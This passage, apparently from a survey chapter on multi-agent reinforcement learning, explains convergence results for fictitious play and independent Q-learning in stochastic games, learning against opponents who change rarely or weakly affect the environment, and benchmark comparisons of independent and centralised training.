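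Next, consider the sum of the two players' estimated values in a state, $\bar v=\hat v^1+\hat v^2$. When the Q-values sum to zero, this is the players' combined overestimate. Let $b^1$ and $b^2$ be their current best replies, and let $\bar Q$ be the sum of their Q-values. Player 1's belief moves towards $b^2$, so its estimated value moves towards $\hat Q^1(b^1,b^2)$. The same is true of player 2, and adding the two gives

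$$\frac{d\bar v}{dt}=\bar Q(b^1,b^2)-\bar v.$$

Harris used this equation in 1998 for games with fixed zero-sum payoffs. In those games $\bar Q$ is zero, so $\bar v$ shrinks exponentially and the beliefs approach an equilibrium. In the earlier matching-pennies example, the players' expected payoffs added up to 0.6 per round. If the players keep learning about each other while their Q-values stay fixed, the total falls to 0.22 after one unit of time and 0.03 after three. Around the 10,000th visit, three units of time take about 330 visits.

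In a stochastic game, the two players update their Q-values independently, so these need not sum to zero. The right-hand side of the equation can then be positive, and Harris's argument fails. Sayin and colleagues repair it with the function

$$V=\max\Big\{0,\ \bar v-\lambda\max_a|\bar Q(a)|\Big\},$$

where $\lambda$ is slightly more than 1. This is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along the path until it reaches zero and then stays there. Whenever $\bar v$ is above $\lambda\max_a|\bar Q(a)|$, it is also above $\bar Q(b^1,b^2)$, so the equation makes it fall. The players may still be too optimistic, but in the limit their optimism is at most $\lambda$ times the amount by which their Q-values fail to sum to zero.

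That amount also shrinks. As before, the stage payoffs cancel when we add the two Q-value updates, so each update moves $\bar Q(s,a)$ towards $\gamma$ times the expected value of $\bar v$ in the next state. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of $\bar Q$ in any state. The target is then at most $\gamma\lambda M$ plus a vanishing error. In the proof, $\lambda$ is below $1/\gamma$, so $\gamma\lambda M$ is smaller than $M$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1.05$, it is $0.945M$. Repeated updates therefore bring $M$ to zero.

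Matching pennies shows why the beliefs have to settle first. In the earlier calculation, the beliefs stayed fixed and the players' optimism grew with every Q-value update. If the beliefs had settled after the first update, the estimated values would have summed to 0.54 instead of 1.14. The next target for $\bar Q$ would then have been 0.486, below its current value of 0.54, so the optimism would have faded.

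Finally, each player's estimated value approaches the minimax value of its own current Q-values, written $\mathrm{val}^i$:

$$0\le\hat v^i(s)-\mathrm{val}^i\big(\hat Q^i(s)\big)\le\bar v(s)+\max_a|\bar Q(s,a)|.$$

Both terms on the right tend to zero, so the Q-value update becomes Shapley's minimax iteration with small steps and a vanishing error. That iteration shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ and has a single fixed point, so both players' Q-values converge to those of the game's stationary equilibria, and their beliefs about strategy also approach equilibrium.

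The theorem is stated as convergence to some stationary equilibrium, but the argument establishes only that the beliefs approach the set of equilibria. If there are several, the beliefs may keep moving among them, as they do in Moon's one-state example described earlier.

### Where the conditions matter

The proof uses the zero-sum structure in two places. First, the stage payoffs cancel, so the update for $\bar Q$ has no constant term that would keep $\bar Q$ from shrinking to zero. Second, the last step requires each auxiliary game to have a single minimax value that both players' estimates can approach, which a general-sum game may lack because its equilibria can have different values.

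The players must also visit every state infinitely often, because they revise their beliefs about a state only when they are in it. Sayin and Cetiner (2022) explain in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* that if the players wrongly believe a state is bad, their best replies may keep them away from it, so they never correct the belief. Their beliefs may then converge to a self-confirming equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium.

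Ozdaglar and colleagues guarantee enough visits by requiring that, whatever the players do, the game has a positive chance of getting from any state to any other within a finite number of stages. Many games don't meet this condition. In the earlier game with a rich and a poor state, two players who always defect never return to the rich state. The Big Match fails the condition more severely, because once the learner plays Top, the game never leaves the state it has entered.

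### Nearly zero-sum games and unknown payoffs

If the stage payoffs sum to at most $d$ in absolute value, rather than exactly zero, Sayin and colleagues show that in the long run each player's Q-values are within

$$\frac{d\,(1+\gamma)}{\gamma\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the fixed point of that player's minimax iteration. Suppose that payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and that $d=0.01$. At $\gamma=0.8$ the bound is 0.56, while no strategy can be worth more than 5. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 201, and no strategy can be worth more than 100. A small departure from zero-sum payoffs is therefore provably harmless only if the players are fairly impatient. The bound also covers only the Q-values and does not place the beliefs about strategy near an equilibrium.

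In the model-free version, the players know neither their payoff functions nor the transition probabilities. They still see the state, their own payoffs and each other's actions. Each player takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise its best reply. It updates the Q-value only of the joint action that occurred, using the payoff it received and its estimate for the state that followed. Under somewhat stronger conditions on the step sizes, which the pair in the table also meets, the Q-values end up within

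$$\epsilon D\,\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of their equilibrium values, where $D$ is the sum of the two players' largest absolute payoffs, divided by $1-\gamma$.

Sayin and colleagues ran both versions on a zero-sum game with three states, four actions per player, random payoffs and transitions, and a discount factor of 0.8. The model-free version used $\epsilon = 0.02$. In both versions, the estimated values approached the true minimax values and their sum approached zero, but the model-free estimates converged more slowly and were noisier. One reason is that some joint actions are rare. A joint action that requires each player to pick a particular action at random occurs on average once in 40,000 visits to the state.

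The bound explains little of this success, because it allows an error of 9 in Q-values that cannot exceed 5 when payoffs are at most 1. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would require the players to explore only about once in 900 stages, which would make the rare joint actions far rarer. The evidence that 2% exploration does little harm therefore comes from a single simulated game. Players can reach an exact equilibrium by reducing $\epsilon$ over time at a suitable rate.

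Exploration relaxes the condition on visits. The condition now requires only that some sequence of actions lead from any state to any other, because the players will eventually try that sequence by chance.

Ozdaglar and colleagues also describe a version for players who cannot see each other's actions. It resembles independent Q-learning, but each player keeps a separate estimate of each state's value and updates it more slowly than the action values. An ordinary independent Q-learner uses the highest current action value in a state as that state's value, so the two change at the same speed. The players choose actions by a smoothed best reply, which gives every action some probability. A temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing, as in the earlier Q-learning examples. In zero-sum games, the estimated state values converge to within a multiple of $\tau$ of the equilibrium values, and that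 multiple is about 150 when each player has four actions and the discount factor is 0.8. Even learners that know nothing of an opponent can therefore approach equilibrium if they update state values more slowly, but only a very low temperature guarantees that they get close.

### Sharing one estimate of the future

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) proved a similar result at about the same time by avoiding the main difficulty. In their continuous-time model, both players share one estimate of the continuation payoffs, a slowly changing average of the payoffs in the auxiliary games. One player's estimate is therefore always the negative of the other's, so every auxiliary game stays zero-sum and Harris's original argument applies. The players adjust their strategies in every state at once, but the paper also considers a version closer to actual play, where the game is in one state at a time.

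Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics*, turned this model into a learning rule with separate stages. Each player estimates the future from the strategies that both players' past actions suggest. If two players in a zero-sum game start with opposite estimates, their estimates stay opposite without any need to communicate. Sayin and colleagues had considered such a rule and called it unnatural, because a player would forecast its own behaviour from how often it has played each action, even though it intends to play a best reply.

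The rule also works in identical-interest games, where all players receive the same payoff. Baudin and Laraki prove that play then converges to the set of stationary equilibria, provided that the game can reach every state whatever the players do. The proof tracks the expected common payoff, which rises when one player shifts its frequencies towards a best reply. If both players shift at once, their combined changes may lower it, but the loss in round $n$ is only of order $1/n^2$, so the total loss is finite. The expected payoff therefore rises apart from small setbacks, and the estimates of future payoffs follow it.

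In these games, the players can learn strategies and continuation payoffs at the same speed. Learning continuation payoffs slowly matters more in zero-sum games. There, if the players learn these payoffs at a fixed fraction of the speed at which they learn strategies, the continuous-time version of the rule is only guaranteed to come near an equilibrium, with an error proportional to that fraction. To reach an exact equilibrium, Baudin and Laraki have the players halve the fraction at times they can calculate in advance.

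Convergence in an identical-interest game does not mean the players do well. In the climbing game described earlier, row 2 with column 2 is an equilibrium with a payoff of 7, and staying there is consistent with the theorem even though both players could get 11.

The proof does not carry over to the rule of Sayin and colleagues. Each player in that rule assumes that it will play its best reply in the next state, so two players with different beliefs estimate the same payoff differently, and their auxiliary games no longer have identical interests. In 2022, Baudin and Laraki listed the rule's convergence in identical-interest stochastic games as an open problem.

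A later version, in Baudin and Laraki's *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, drops the assumption that players know the game. Players still have to see each other's actions, but they estimate their average payoffs and the transition probabilities from noisy observations, and choose actions by smoothed best replies. In identical-interest games, the frequencies of their actions converge to equilibria of a slightly altered game, in which players also gain a little from randomising. In zero-sum games, the frequencies come near such equilibria, and how near depends on how fast the players revise their estimates of future payoffs.

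### Games in which one player controls each transition

Sayin shows convergence in some games that are neither zero-sum nor identical-interest as a whole. In each state of these games, only one player's action affects the next state, though which player that is may vary by state. Turn-based board games are one example. The stage payoffs may be opposed in some states and identical in others, and the players may have different discount factors.

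The players divide time into epochs, with one stage in the first epoch, two in the second, and so on. They keep separate beliefs for each state and each number of stages left in the epoch, and choose actions by smoothed best replies. The stationarity assumption is therefore weaker, since a player assumes only that the opponent acts the same way whenever the game is in the same state with the same number of stages left.

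The proof works backwards from the last stage of an epoch, where the players face only the stage payoffs because nothing follows. These payoffs never change and are either zero-sum or the same for every player, so beliefs about the last stage converge. The payoffs one stage earlier then converge, so beliefs about that stage do too, and the argument repeats back to the start of the epoch.

At each of these earlier stages, the continuation payoffs depend only on the action of the player who controls the transition. The other player's action cannot change its own continuation payoff, so that payoff does not affect its best reply. We can therefore replace that payoff with whatever keeps the game zero-sum or identical-interest, without changing how either player plays. This replacement is not possible in general if both players affect the transition.

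The cycling example of Schoenmakers and colleagues also has a single controller, but it does not contradict this result because its second state falls outside the theorem. In that state, player 1 earns exactly two more from bottom than from top whatever player 2 does, while player 2 does better with left if player 1 plays top and with right if player 1 plays bottom. Identical or opposed payoffs cannot produce this combination. With such payoffs, if player 1's gain from changing rows is the same in both columns, player 2's gain from changing columns must be the same in both rows.

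The learning processes also differ. In the example, players revise whole plans for an endless game with no discounting, and player 1's best choice in one state depends on what player 2 does in both states. With epochs, play in the later stages settles first. At each earlier stage, player 1 then has one best action in the second state whatever player 2 does there, unless player 1 is indifferent, and player 2 can learn to match that action. But the resulting strategies depend on the number of stages left, so they form an equilibrium of a finite game rather than a stationary equilibrium of the original one. The players must also agree on when each epoch begins.

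### What the limit leaves out

The theorem concerns the limit, but the players' goal is a discounted sum of payoffs, so it doesn't show that the stationarity assumption is harmless in zero-sum games. With the discount factor of 0.8 used in the simulations, the first 20 stages account for about 99% of that sum, and a player could lose heavily in those stages and still have beliefs that converge. The theorem does imply that a player who looks ahead after many visits to every state will estimate its future payoffs almost correctly, if both players are by then close to equilibrium.

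Whether they are is less clear, because the theorem is about beliefs, not actions. A player whose beliefs have converged knows the other's equilibrium strategy and the value of every state, but it still plays a single best reply at each stage rather than its own equilibrium mixture, which exists only as the other player's belief about it. The true probabilities of its next action therefore remain 0 and 1, even where the other player believes they are one half.

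This does no harm if the other player uses the same rule, because that player also ignores the pattern. Against anyone else, a player can earn far less than it expects, like the fictitious player that lost every round of matching pennies. A player that actually used its equilibrium mixture could not be exploited this way. In zero-sum games, the stationary model therefore leads two learners that use the same rule to estimate the game's value correctly, but it doesn't protect either of them from earning less than that value against a different opponent.

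### Unequal learning rates

Both players must also learn at similar speeds. Sayin and Cetiner study two players who use the same rule with different step sizes. Let $d_\alpha$ be the long-run ratio of the smaller strategy step to the larger, and $d_\beta$ the same ratio for the Q-value steps. They prove convergence in zero-sum games if

$$\gamma\le d_\alpha d_\beta.$$

With equal speeds, any discount factor below 1 will do. We can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the game continues after each stage, which turns the condition into a limit on its expected length:

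| Ratio of strategy steps | Ratio of Q-value steps | Largest $\gamma$ covered | Expected length in stages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.3 |

When players learn at different speeds, their Q-values can end up further from summing to zero, but this matters less when the horizon is short. In a repeated game with one state and no weight on the future, the condition allows any fixed ratio between the players' learning speeds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so players with different speeds may well converge in longer games too. It does not cover players whose step sizes shrink at different rates, such as $(c+1)^{-0.51}$ and $(c+1)^{-0.6}$, because the ratio then tends to zero.

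Requiring matching step sizes is a serious restriction, because independent learners have little reason to choose them. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020) instead studied players who gradually adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoff, and their guarantee for zero-sum games requires one player to learn much faster than the other. The players then have to agree beforehand on who will learn faster.

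### How long convergence takes

None of the convergence theorems for these forms of fictitious play bounds how many rounds the players need. Their proofs approximate the learning process by a continuous path, which gives no rate. No fast rate can hold for all stochastic games when players weigh all observations equally, because stochastic games include the slow one-state examples described earlier, where halving the error takes 16 or even 256 times as many rounds.

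Methods with finite-time guarantees usually have other limitations. Daskalakis and colleagues bound the time until the players first come close to equilibrium, but the players may then move away, and the game must have a positive chance of stopping at every stage. Wei and others, and Cen and others, proved in 2021 that the players' current strategies approach equilibrium at a known rate in discounted zero-sum games. According to Ozdaglar and colleagues, however, both methods need accurate estimates of the payoffs from those strategies. To learn these estimates in the method of Wei and others, the players must coordinate over several stages while they gather data.

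The more recent *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) limits how the players affect each other by giving each player a local state that depends only on that player's own actions. Payoffs may still depend on everyone's states and actions, as when robots move independently but compete for the same space. An opponent who learns therefore changes the learner's payoffs but not its transition probabilities, so the stationary model's assumption about transitions is correct.

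Each player sees only its own state, actions and payoffs, and updates after every stage without coordinating with the others. For any payoffs, its average regret against the best fixed stationary strategy falls, with high probability, in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ stages, ignoring logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many stages therefore cut the regret to a tenth. The time needed depends on the size of each player's own state space, not on the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

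However, the guarantee implies only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by committing to one fixed strategy while the others acted as they did. Like external regret in the earlier examples, this definition does not account for how the others would have responded. Under a further stability condition on the payoffs, the players' current strategies converge to an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium, but again the result gives no rate of convergence.

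Etesami also describes two recent results for games of this kind that need more structure in the payoffs. Nakhleh and others (2025) proved that a form of fictitious play converges to a Nash equilibrium when a single function captures every player's incentives. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) showed that players in such games can learn an approximate equilibrium without communicating, even if they see only part of their own local states. The amount of data they need grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

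## Opponents who change rarely or react weakly

Etesami's guarantee depends on no player being able to affect another's transitions. The learner's errors can also stay small if the opponent holds her strategy fixed for long periods or changes it only a few times, or if the players have little effect on one another's observations.

### Holding strategies fixed in phases

Players can make the stationarity assumption true for a while by agreeing not to change. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide play into exploration phases, and players revise their strategies only when a phase ends. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and need not know that there are other players. In every phase it does the following:

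1. It keeps to one deterministic stationary strategy, except that it sometimes takes a random action.
2. It uses Q-learning to estimate the value of each of its actions in each state.
3. At the end of the phase, it keeps its strategy if the estimates put it within a small tolerance of the best. Otherwise it switches to one that looks nearly best, or stays put anyway with a fixed probability called inertia.

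Within a phase, each player faces an MDP, so its estimates approach the correct values if the phase is long enough. This removes the tracking error caused by the other players' learning. Influence error remains because each player still chooses its next strategy as if the others would never change theirs.

Inertia stops the players from always switching at the same time. In the earlier game, two players need to choose different actions but always choose the same one as each other. With an inertia of one half, exactly one of them would switch half the time, and they would then coordinate.

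Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for weakly acyclic games. In these games, the players can reach an equilibrium from any deterministic strategies if one player at a time improves its strategy by switching to a suitable best reply. Games where all players have the same payoffs and discount factor are weakly acyclic. If the phases are long enough, the players are eventually in equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, the players settle permanently on one equilibrium. The tolerance must be smaller than the smallest non-zero gap between two action values, and the players cannot calculate that gap without knowing the game.

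In the simulations, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and the state shows with 70% reliability whether both cooperated at the previous stage. Like the game with a rich and a poor state, this one has a cooperative equilibrium and one in which both players always defect. Arslan and Yüksel ran the learners alongside an ideal process in which players know their exact best replies:

| Stages per phase | Share of phases in equilibrium | Share matching the ideal process |
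|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With phases of 1,000 stages, the learners are nearly always in equilibrium, but often not the one they would have reached with exact calculation. Estimation noise probably led them to the other equilibrium, which matters because cooperation yields higher payoffs than defection.

The method fails in games such as matching pennies, which has no deterministic equilibrium, so at the end of every phase one of the players would do better by changing strategy.

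### Why a player might not comply

A self-interested player may do better by breaking the rule. The earlier two-by-two game from Fudenberg and Kreps is weakly acyclic, so the theorem applies when both players follow the rule. The row player then ends up earning 2, but it could earn 3 by ignoring its estimates and always playing row 1.

An opponent who adapts can also exploit a player who keeps a strategy fixed. Suppose a player in matching pennies shows heads throughout a phase, except in 10% of rounds, when it chooses at random. It shows heads 95% of the time, so an opponent who notices can win an average of 0.9 per round until the phase ends.

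Impatient players also gain little from a rule that benefits them only after a phase of 1,000 stages. These objections matter less when one designer programs all the players and wants them to reach an equilibrium.

### Phases that do not line up

Agreeing on common dates is a form of coordination. Etesami describes earlier methods for games with independent transitions that needed a signal to every player when an episode ended. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each player choose its own phase lengths, as long as they are all between $T$ and $RT$ stages for a fixed ratio $R$. One player may then change its strategy in the middle of another's phase, which brings back tracking error.

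Their remedy is a constant learning rate. Suppose a player has visited a state and taken the same action there 1,000 times when the opponent changes. The next 50 visits make up less than 5% of the average if the learning rate is $1/n$ on the $n$th visit, but more than 98% if it is a constant 0.08. A constant rate leaves some noise in the estimates forever, so the theorem requires a small rate and long phases.

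The proof groups the revisions into active periods, separated by quiet ones of at least $T/N$ stages, where $N$ is the number of players. The estimates recover during the quiet periods. In each active period, every player has at most $R+1$ chances to revise, and there is some probability that all but one of them stay put through inertia. Play can therefore reach an equilibrium through best replies by one player at a time, and players with accurate estimates have no reason to leave it. In weakly acyclic games, the probability of being in equilibrium at any late stage can again be made as close to 1 as desired.

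Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the method on a game with two players, two states and a discount factor of 0.8. Matching the other player's action always lowers the immediate cost, but in the high-cost state, choosing different actions makes a move to the low-cost state much more likely. Phases lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 stages. Over 500 trials, the share of trials in equilibrium rose from 26% at the start, about what random strategies would give, to 62% after 10,000 stages and 98% after 40,000, by which time each player had had only about four chances to revise its strategy.

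The guarantee weakens as the players' phase lengths diverge. If one player revises its policy thousands of times during another's phase, the slower player's data come from play against thousands of different policies. A longer $T$ helps only if the faster player slows down too.

### Opponents who switch only a few times

Sometimes nobody has agreed to hold still, but the opponent happens to change seldom. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* gives a method whose losses depend on how much she changes, without the learner having to know this in advance or see her actions. The game consists of $K$ episodes, and she keeps one strategy within each. The method has regret of order

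$$\min\left\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\right\},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the game. Here $L$ is one more than the number of times she switches. $C$ measures how far her strategies lie from a fixed mixture of them, the one that holds the learner's payoff lowest, added up over all stages and episodes.

The benchmark for regret is what the learner could guarantee itself in each episode if the opponent were limited, in each state, to the strategies she used there. Against a fixed opponent, this is the value of a best reply. The benchmark is lower when the opponent's strategies are more varied, but it is never below the value of the game.

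For a million episodes, the formula gives these orders of magnitude:

| Opponent | Measure of change | Regret | Per episode |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Never changes | $C=0$ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Switches nine times | $L=10$ | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| Approaches the mixture, at distance $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$ | $C\approx 2{,}000$ | 2,300 | 0.002 |
| Keeps changing by a large amount | $C\approx K$ | 11,000 | 0.011 |

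The third opponent changes in every episode, so counting switches would be no help, but the changes soon become small.

The method controls tracking error by adjusting how far back the learner averages. It divides the visits to each state into epochs, each $1+\eta$ times as long as the last, and estimates the state's value from the latest complete epoch. With $\eta=0.1$, an epoch covers about 9% of all visits up to its end, and with $\eta=0.01$ about 1%. The regret is of order $\eta C+\sqrt{K/\eta}$, so a smaller $\eta$ reduces the regret from old data but increases the regret from noise.

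The learner also tests whether the opponent has changed, which fictitious play never does. It starts with estimates of its rewards that are deliberately too high. Against a fixed opponent, these estimates should fall towards the rewards the learner receives. If the total gap between the two grows larger than a fixed opponent could plausibly cause, the learner discards its estimates and starts again.

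Restarting can help a lot even in games where fictitious play cycles. In Shapley's game, each player changes its action only about 15 times in the first million rounds, because the runs of the same action keep getting longer, yet a fictitious player wins only about half the rounds. For opponents who switch rarely, the paper cites a 2021 method by Wei and Luo whose regret is also of order $\sqrt{LK}$, but measured against the best reply in every episode. That method would lose about 4,000 rounds in a million, ignoring constants, against an opponent who followed this schedule regardless of what the learner did.

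Neither measure of change covers influence error. Suppose each episode is one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects forever, so she switches at most once. A learner that always defects has no regret, because the benchmark is only 1 once the opponent has used both actions. But the learner would have earned 3 in every episode by always cooperating.

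It is also unknown whether $K^{2/3}$ is the best possible rate when the opponent changes constantly. The best known lower bound is only $\sqrt K$, which would be 1,000 in the table's last row.

### Weak influence on the environment

A learner does not need a stationary opponent if the opponent's behaviour hardly affects the learner's data. Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026), in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, study players who affect a shared environment only slightly. Fishing boats are one example, if the fish population depends mostly on natural conditions and only a little on each boat's catch.

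No player sees the environment's full state. Each receives a signal from it, remembers a summary of past signals, and has a local state of its own. Its model gives the probability of each signal for each combination of memory and local state. In an empirical evidence equilibrium, which Dudebout and Shamma introduced in 2012, two conditions hold:

- Each player's strategy is optimal if its model is correct.
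- Each model matches the long-run frequencies of the signals, given the player's memory and local state, when everyone uses these strategies.

The models can still be wrong, as in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because they leave out how a player's actions change later signals. Remembering more can correct other mistakes. In the earlier example of two-stage trips, a learner that remembered the opponent's last action would have noticed that L nearly always follows L and chosen to go.

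Hamed and colleagues measure coupling by comparing the true transition probabilities with a version in which actions have no effect. For the environment, take the current state and joint action where the two differ most, and add up the absolute differences in the probabilities of the next state. Call this $\varepsilon_\Phi$, and let $\varepsilon_\varphi$ be the corresponding number for the players' local states. With $N$ players, the coupling value is

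$$\lambda=\varepsilon_\Phi+N\varepsilon_\varphi.$$

In the game with a rich and a poor state, the players' actions fully determine the next state. The closest version in which actions have no effect picks the next state by coin toss, so the original game has $\lambda=1$. If actions determined the next state only 10% of the time and a coin toss determined it the rest of the time, $\lambda$ would be 0.1.

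The players learn in rounds. In each round they choose the actions with the highest Q-values, fit their models to the resulting signals, and update their Q-values once. If a player's model is always within $\varepsilon$ of another model for the probability of every signal, the Q-values from the two models end up within

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,n\,G}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of each other, where $n$ is the number of signals and $G$ the largest absolute stage payoff. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears twice, as in the earlier general bound. With two signals, payoffs between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.22 at $\gamma=0.7$, where no Q-value can exceed 3.33. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 200, twice the largest possible Q-value.

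Weak coupling keeps $\varepsilon$ small, because changes in the players' strategies can then shift the signal frequencies only slightly. This limits tracking error. Weak coupling also limits influence error, because a player's own actions then have little effect on later signals.

Small errors in Q-values can make a player switch between two actions that are almost equally good. The theorem therefore assumes an equilibrium in which the best action beats the second best by some gap in every situation. If the gap is more than twice the error in the Q-values, every player chooses its equilibrium action. The signal frequencies then stop changing, and the remaining error is multiplied by $\gamma$ each round. In the example with $\gamma=0.7$, a gap above 0.44 is enough. An equilibrium in which a player randomises has no gap, so the theorem does not cover it. Hamed and colleagues also prove convergence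 for players who choose by smoothed best replies. That result needs no gap, but it requires weaker coupling at lower temperatures.

Their numerical example has two players, four environment states and a discount factor of 0.7. Each player sees one of two signals and remembers the last one. A parameter $\alpha$ mixes transitions that depend on actions with transitions that do not. At $\alpha=0.9$ the strategies converged, but at $\alpha=1$ the second player's strategy cycled, with both exact and smoothed best replies. Coupling at $\alpha=0.9$ is not weak, because the local states alone contribute about 1.5 to $\lambda$, given the action-free transitions in the example. Hamed and colleagues report that convergence is common well beyond the range their proof covers, but the example shows that a modest increase in coupling can prevent it.

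Two features of the theorem limit its use. It assumes unlimited play under fixed strategies for each model update, so it ignores the lag and noise of real learning. Also, $\lambda$ includes each player's effect on its own local state. A robot that decides where to move, or a firm that decides how much stock to hold, usually has a large effect on its own state even if it barely affects anyone else.

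### Many small players

One player's influence can also be small because there are many others. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011) studies games in which each player has its own state, and its payoffs and transitions depend on the others only through the share of them in each state. With 100 other players and ten states, a player tracking these shares exactly would have to distinguish about 4.3 trillion possible combinations. The usual approximation is a mean field equilibrium, in which each player assumes that the shares stay at their long-run average and responds only to its own state.

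Suppose that each of $m$ other players is in a good state half the time, independently of the rest. One of them changing state moves the share in the good state by $1/m$, while random fluctuations typically move it by about $1/(2\sqrt m)$:

| Other players | Effect of one player | Typical fluctuation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Both errors disappear in a large population, but influence error disappears much faster, as it did for the energy consumers in the earlier example.

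A large number of firms does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate. If one firm has 40% of a market, its decisions matter to every rival, however many small firms share the rest. Adlakha and colleagues relate this to returns to scale. When a larger state, such as higher product quality or more experience, brings diminishing returns, no firm becomes dominant and the approximation becomes accurate as the number of firms rises. If returns are increasing instead, a few firms may become dominant, and the approximation can be poor.

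The players' random shocks must also be independent. Suppose that 90% of firms are in the good state during a boom and 10% during a slump, and that booms and slumps are equally common. A prediction based on the long-run average of 50% is wrong by 40 percentage points at every date, even with a million firms. A population that learns together causes a similar problem. A large population also helps little when a player deals mainly with a few neighbours. A driver at a junction has to predict what the driver opposite will do, and the average driver's behaviour may be a poor guide.

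### Independent learners on benchmarks

In most applications of multi-agent reinforcement learning, none of these conditions holds exactly, but independent learners often do well anyway. The usual alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a shared critic, which is a program that estimates values, uses information from all the agents. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

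Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that independent agents did as well as or better than leading centralised methods on that benchmark. The agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes of strategy in a single update. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that PPO may be robust to some forms of non-stationarity. Small updates would keep recent data relevant, just as gradual change in an opponent does. The agents also share a reward, and the enemy does not learn, as in the earlier StarCraft experiments.

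Later results on the same benchmark depend heavily on the task. *HyPOLE* (2026) adds formal specifications of the task to the training of existing methods. In its experiments, all methods performed about equally on an easy map with three soldiers per side. On a hard map called MMM2, neither independent Q-learning nor QTRAN, a centralised method, won any battles. With the added specifications, independent Q-learning won about 5% and QTRAN still won none, so independence was not the only obstacle.

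The design of the reward can matter more. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) tested agents that received only sparse rewards. Independent PPO never won on three maps, including the easy one with three soldiers. This is stronger evidence of the difficulty of learning from rare rewards than of the effect of changing teammates.

Elsewhere, centralised training has had a clearer advantage. In *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026), agents play a design board game that mixes cooperation and competition. A version of PPO with a shared critic learned faster than independent learners and kept earning more. But the shared critic also sees more of the game, so its advantage could come from this extra information as well as from better handling of the other agents' learning. Researchers still choose independent PPO for new applications.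 *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) uses it because it is simple and has been a strong baseline in cooperative tasks, but notes that it only approximates the correct multi-agent update.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) covers games in which the agents' interests partly conflict. Independent learning consistently matched or beat centralised training in games that rewarded sustained reciprocity, while centralised training did better where agents had to coordinate or prevent free-riding. The paper attributes the first result to centralised training destabilising reciprocal behaviour that independent learners discover gradually. But its seven independent methods include LOLA, which predicts how the opponents will learn, so their combined results cannot show how well agents do when they treat the others as stationary. Comparing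 LOLA with the other six would be more informative.

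## Models that allow the opponent to learn

LOLA drops much of the stationarity assumption. Other methods keep more of it and usually need less computation. The smallest change is to give older observations less weight.

### Forgetting old observations

Ordinary fictitious play takes a smaller step after each new action. Geometric fictitious play uses a constant step $z$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\pi^2_{k+1}=(1-z)\,\hat\pi^2_k+z\,a^2_k.$$

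A large step keeps the belief up to date but bases it on few observations. Suppose the opponent's probability of heads rises by $d$ per round. Once the starting belief has faded, the learner's forecast for the next round is too low by $d/z$ on average. Chance adds an error of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{z/(2-z)}$ when the probability is near one half. With a rise of 0.001 per round, which takes the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 in 600 rounds, the errors are:

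| Step $z$ | Lag | Noise | Combined (root mean square) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.202 |

In the earlier calculation, weighting all observations equally left the learner 0.3 behind. The best constant step size is about $(16d^2)^{1/3}$, or 0.025 here. If the opponent's drift $d$ is eight times slower, the best step size is a quarter as large, but the combined error only halves.

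To choose $z$ well, the learner has to know how fast the opponent changes. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (Smyrnakis and Leslie, 2011) instead adjusts the rate of forgetting using the opponent's observed actions. The learner multiplies its old counts by a factor $\lambda$ before adding the latest action, so $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary fictitious play and $\lambda=0$ counts only the last action. After each round, the learner moves $\lambda$ slightly in the direction that would have given the latest action a higher predicted probability. In three simulated tasks, including assigning vehicles to targets and managing a disaster, this method converged at least as fast as geometric fictitious play. The tasks come from decentralised optimisation, where the players serve a common objective, so they do not show how well the method works against an opponent who tries to mislead it.

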